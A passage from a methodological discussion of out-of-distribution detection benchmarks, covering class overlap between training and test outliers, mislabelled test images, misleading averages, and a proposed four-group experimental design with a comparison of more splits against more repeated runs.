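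ImageNet has a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their Tiny ImageNet classifier with outliers from the 22,000-class collection, excluding images in the standard thousand classes, and used 800 of those thousand as test outliers. But Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) show in *In or Out?* that ImageNet's classes overlap. For example, the larger collection's "police dog" class mostly shows German shepherds, which are one of the standard thousand classes. The network may therefore have trained on some of the kinds of objects it was later tested on, which could partly explain its unusually large improvement on that test.

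OpenOOD v1.5 does not allow training outliers to share categories with the test sets. To make training outliers for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, they used the other 800 as training outliers. They provide no training outliers for a classifier of all 1,000 classes because they had difficulty finding images that do not overlap with the test sets. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs under these rules.

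| In-distribution data | Near outliers, ordinary classifier | With outlier exposure | Far outliers, ordinary classifier | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. They attribute the CIFAR-100 gain on near outliers to the similarity between the 597 training classes and Tiny ImageNet. The two sets contain different categories but come from the same parent collection, and banning shared categories does not remove that common source. Similarity is probably not the whole explanation, since outlier exposure also raised the CIFAR-10 result on far outliers by five points.

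### Normal objects among the test outliers

Some images used as test outliers actually show objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of 12 outlier test sets for ImageNet classifiers and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes. The table gives six of the results.

| Test set | Images with an in-distribution object |
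|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category in the outlier test set shows a normal class. Places includes hayfields, although hay is an ImageNet class. Other outlier images include a normal object incidentally, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

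These errors usually make a detector look worse than it is. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of normal images would also accept about 95% of the 57% of Species images that show normal objects, so it would appear to miss 54% of the outliers. Its AUROC would be about 71%, because it would rank a normal image and a mislabelled one in the right order only half the time. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from their Species sample, the share of outliers missed fell by 25.6 percentage points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance.

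A detector trained on outliers can benefit from the same errors. If its training outliers also include hayfields, it learns to flag hay, which counts as a success on the faulty test. The hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark raises a related problem in OpenOOD v1.5. An ImageNet object appears in 41.6% of the set's images, and many of those images probably show one of the 800 classes that serve as training outliers in OpenOOD's 200-class task. The test images and training outliers may therefore show the same kinds of objects, even though they share no category names.

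Removing such images takes manual work. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves for ImageNet objects. ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Even when the labels are clean, differences in resolution or processing can make a detector look better than it is. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out two older test sets because obvious artefacts in their images made detection trivial. *ImageNet-OOD* showed that modern detectors also react strongly to such differences. If the test outliers differ from the normal data in class as well as in resolution or processing, a high AUROC does not show which difference the detector responded to.

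### Averages that hide the worst result

Outlier exposure raised the Places365 scene classifier's average AUROC by 24 points across eight test sets, but nearly two thirds of that gain came from three sets made up of random noise and computer-drawn blobs. AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1% on unfamiliar kinds of scene, which someone sorting holiday photographs is far more likely to come across than random noise.

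Reporting near and far outliers separately, as OpenOOD does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The near outliers for CIFAR-100 are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and their average of 88.3% could come from about 88% on each, or from about 80% on one and 97% on the other. OD-test also averages its results, so a detector with 68% accuracy could still do worse than guessing on many combinations.

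Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the scores within each test instead of averaging their results. They then use statistical tests to find which scores cannot be distinguished from the best, separately for near, middle and far outliers. Ranking prevents one test with unusually large differences from dominating the comparison, but it also hides how large a failure is, since the best-ranked detector may still miss most outliers. Printing the worst result next to the average would show this with little extra work.

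Even the worst result covers only the test sets that someone chose. Mukhoti and colleagues call that choice relatively arbitrary. They found that detectors that scored almost perfectly on standard test sets did consistently worse on generated near outliers.

### What three groups cannot separate

Even with clean test sets and untouched settings, a three-way split cannot show which training outliers are better, because changing the training outliers also changes the test outliers. For example, the splits A / B / C and A / C / B share the in-distribution group A but swap the training and test outliers.

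As a simple model, let t be the number of points a group adds to the AUROC when it supplies the training outliers, and e the number it adds when it supplies the test outliers. The difference between the two splits is then:

AUROC(A / B / C) − AUROC(A / C / B) = (t_B − t_C) + (e_C − e_B)

The experiment measures one number, but two differences are unknown. For the satellite images used by Gawlikowski and colleagues, the difference was 11.5 points, with urban areas as A, non-urban land as B and water as C.

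Running all six orders of the three groups does not solve the problem. Suppose B added five more points in every role. Each split uses B exactly once, so all six results would rise by five points and the differences between them would stay the same. Comparing the results would therefore not reveal that B's value as a training set had changed.

The evidential network trains without outliers, so its results can be used to correct roughly for the difficulty of each test. They differed by 21 points between the two satellite splits, in the same direction, and subtracting that from 11.5 would make water the better training set by about 10 points. But this assumes that a test is equally hard for both detectors, and a detector that already scores 99.2% can gain at most another 0.8 points.

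### A design with four groups

With a fourth group, the researcher can change the training outliers while keeping the test fixed. Group A remains the in-distribution data, and group D provides the test outliers. The researcher trains one detector with B as the outliers, one with C, one with both and one with neither.

In the one-dimensional example, A follows N(0,1), B follows N(3,1) and C follows N(−3,1). Both three-way splits, A / B / C and A / C / B, give an AUROC of 1.7%, which suggests that training on outliers is useless. Now let D follow N(−2,1).

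| Training outliers | AUROC on D |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| B | 7.9% |
| C | 92.1% |
| Half B, half C | 85.5% |

Only the training outliers differ between these rows, so they must cause the differences in the results. Training on C helps, while training on B does serious harm. The mixture avoids the harm but is no better than training without outliers, which readers can see only by comparing it with the first row.

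When this design is applied to real networks, the mixture should contain as many images in total as B or C alone, or else variety and quantity will change together. The detector trained without outliers should also use the same network and the same loss, minus the outlier term, unlike the evidential network in the satellite study.

The result for one choice of A and D may not hold for another, so the groups should rotate through the roles. There are 12 ways to choose A and D, and each gives four results, for a total of 48. These results require only 28 networks because some networks can be tested on more than one group. For each in-distribution group, a researcher trains one network without outliers, three with one outlier group and three with two. The first can be tested on all three other groups, and each network trained on one outlier group can be tested on the remaining two.

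### More splits or more repeats?

Gawlikowski and colleagues trained each of their networks seven times, which would take 196 training runs for the 28 networks. Their results on AID, the aerial dataset with 30 classes, suggest a better use of those runs. The table gives the AUROC of DPN-RS, scored by entropy.

| Split | Average of seven runs | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural / built / built | 98.2% | 0.7 |
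| Random 1 | 94.6% | 0.9 |
| Random 2 | 93.4% | 1.3 |
| Random 3 | 93.8% | 1.5 |
| Random 4 | 95.0% | 0.6 |
| Random 5 | 98.1% | 1.4 |

The standard deviation within a split is between 0.6 and 1.5 points, but the splits' averages differ by up to almost five points. A study that used only the hand-made split would have reported 98.2% with a small error bar. That error bar would show how much the result varies between random starts but would leave out how much it varies with the choice of classes.

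We can estimate how much each kind of repetition helps. After allowing for variation between runs, the variance between splits is about 4.4 squared points, while the average variance between runs is about 1.2. If a researcher uses seven runs to estimate the average AUROC over all possible splits, the typical error is:

- One split, seven runs: √(4.4 + 1.2/7) = 2.1 points
- Seven splits, one run each: √((4.4 + 1.2)/7) = 0.9 points

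Even a hundred runs of one split would leave an error of 2.1 points. These estimates are rough because they come from only six splits of the same 30 classes, and one of those splits was not random.

When comparing two methods, researchers should run both on the same splits. Gawlikowski and colleagues tested a variant of DPN-RS that raises the evidence on outliers instead of lowering it. With entropy as the measure, the variant beat the original on all six AID splits, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. If each method had used different splits, the differences between splits would have hidden a lead that small.

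For the four-group design, a researcher could divide the classes at random five times and train each network once per division. That takes 140 training runs, 56 fewer than training each network seven times on a single division, and it would show whether the ranking of the training outliers depends on which classes are in each group.
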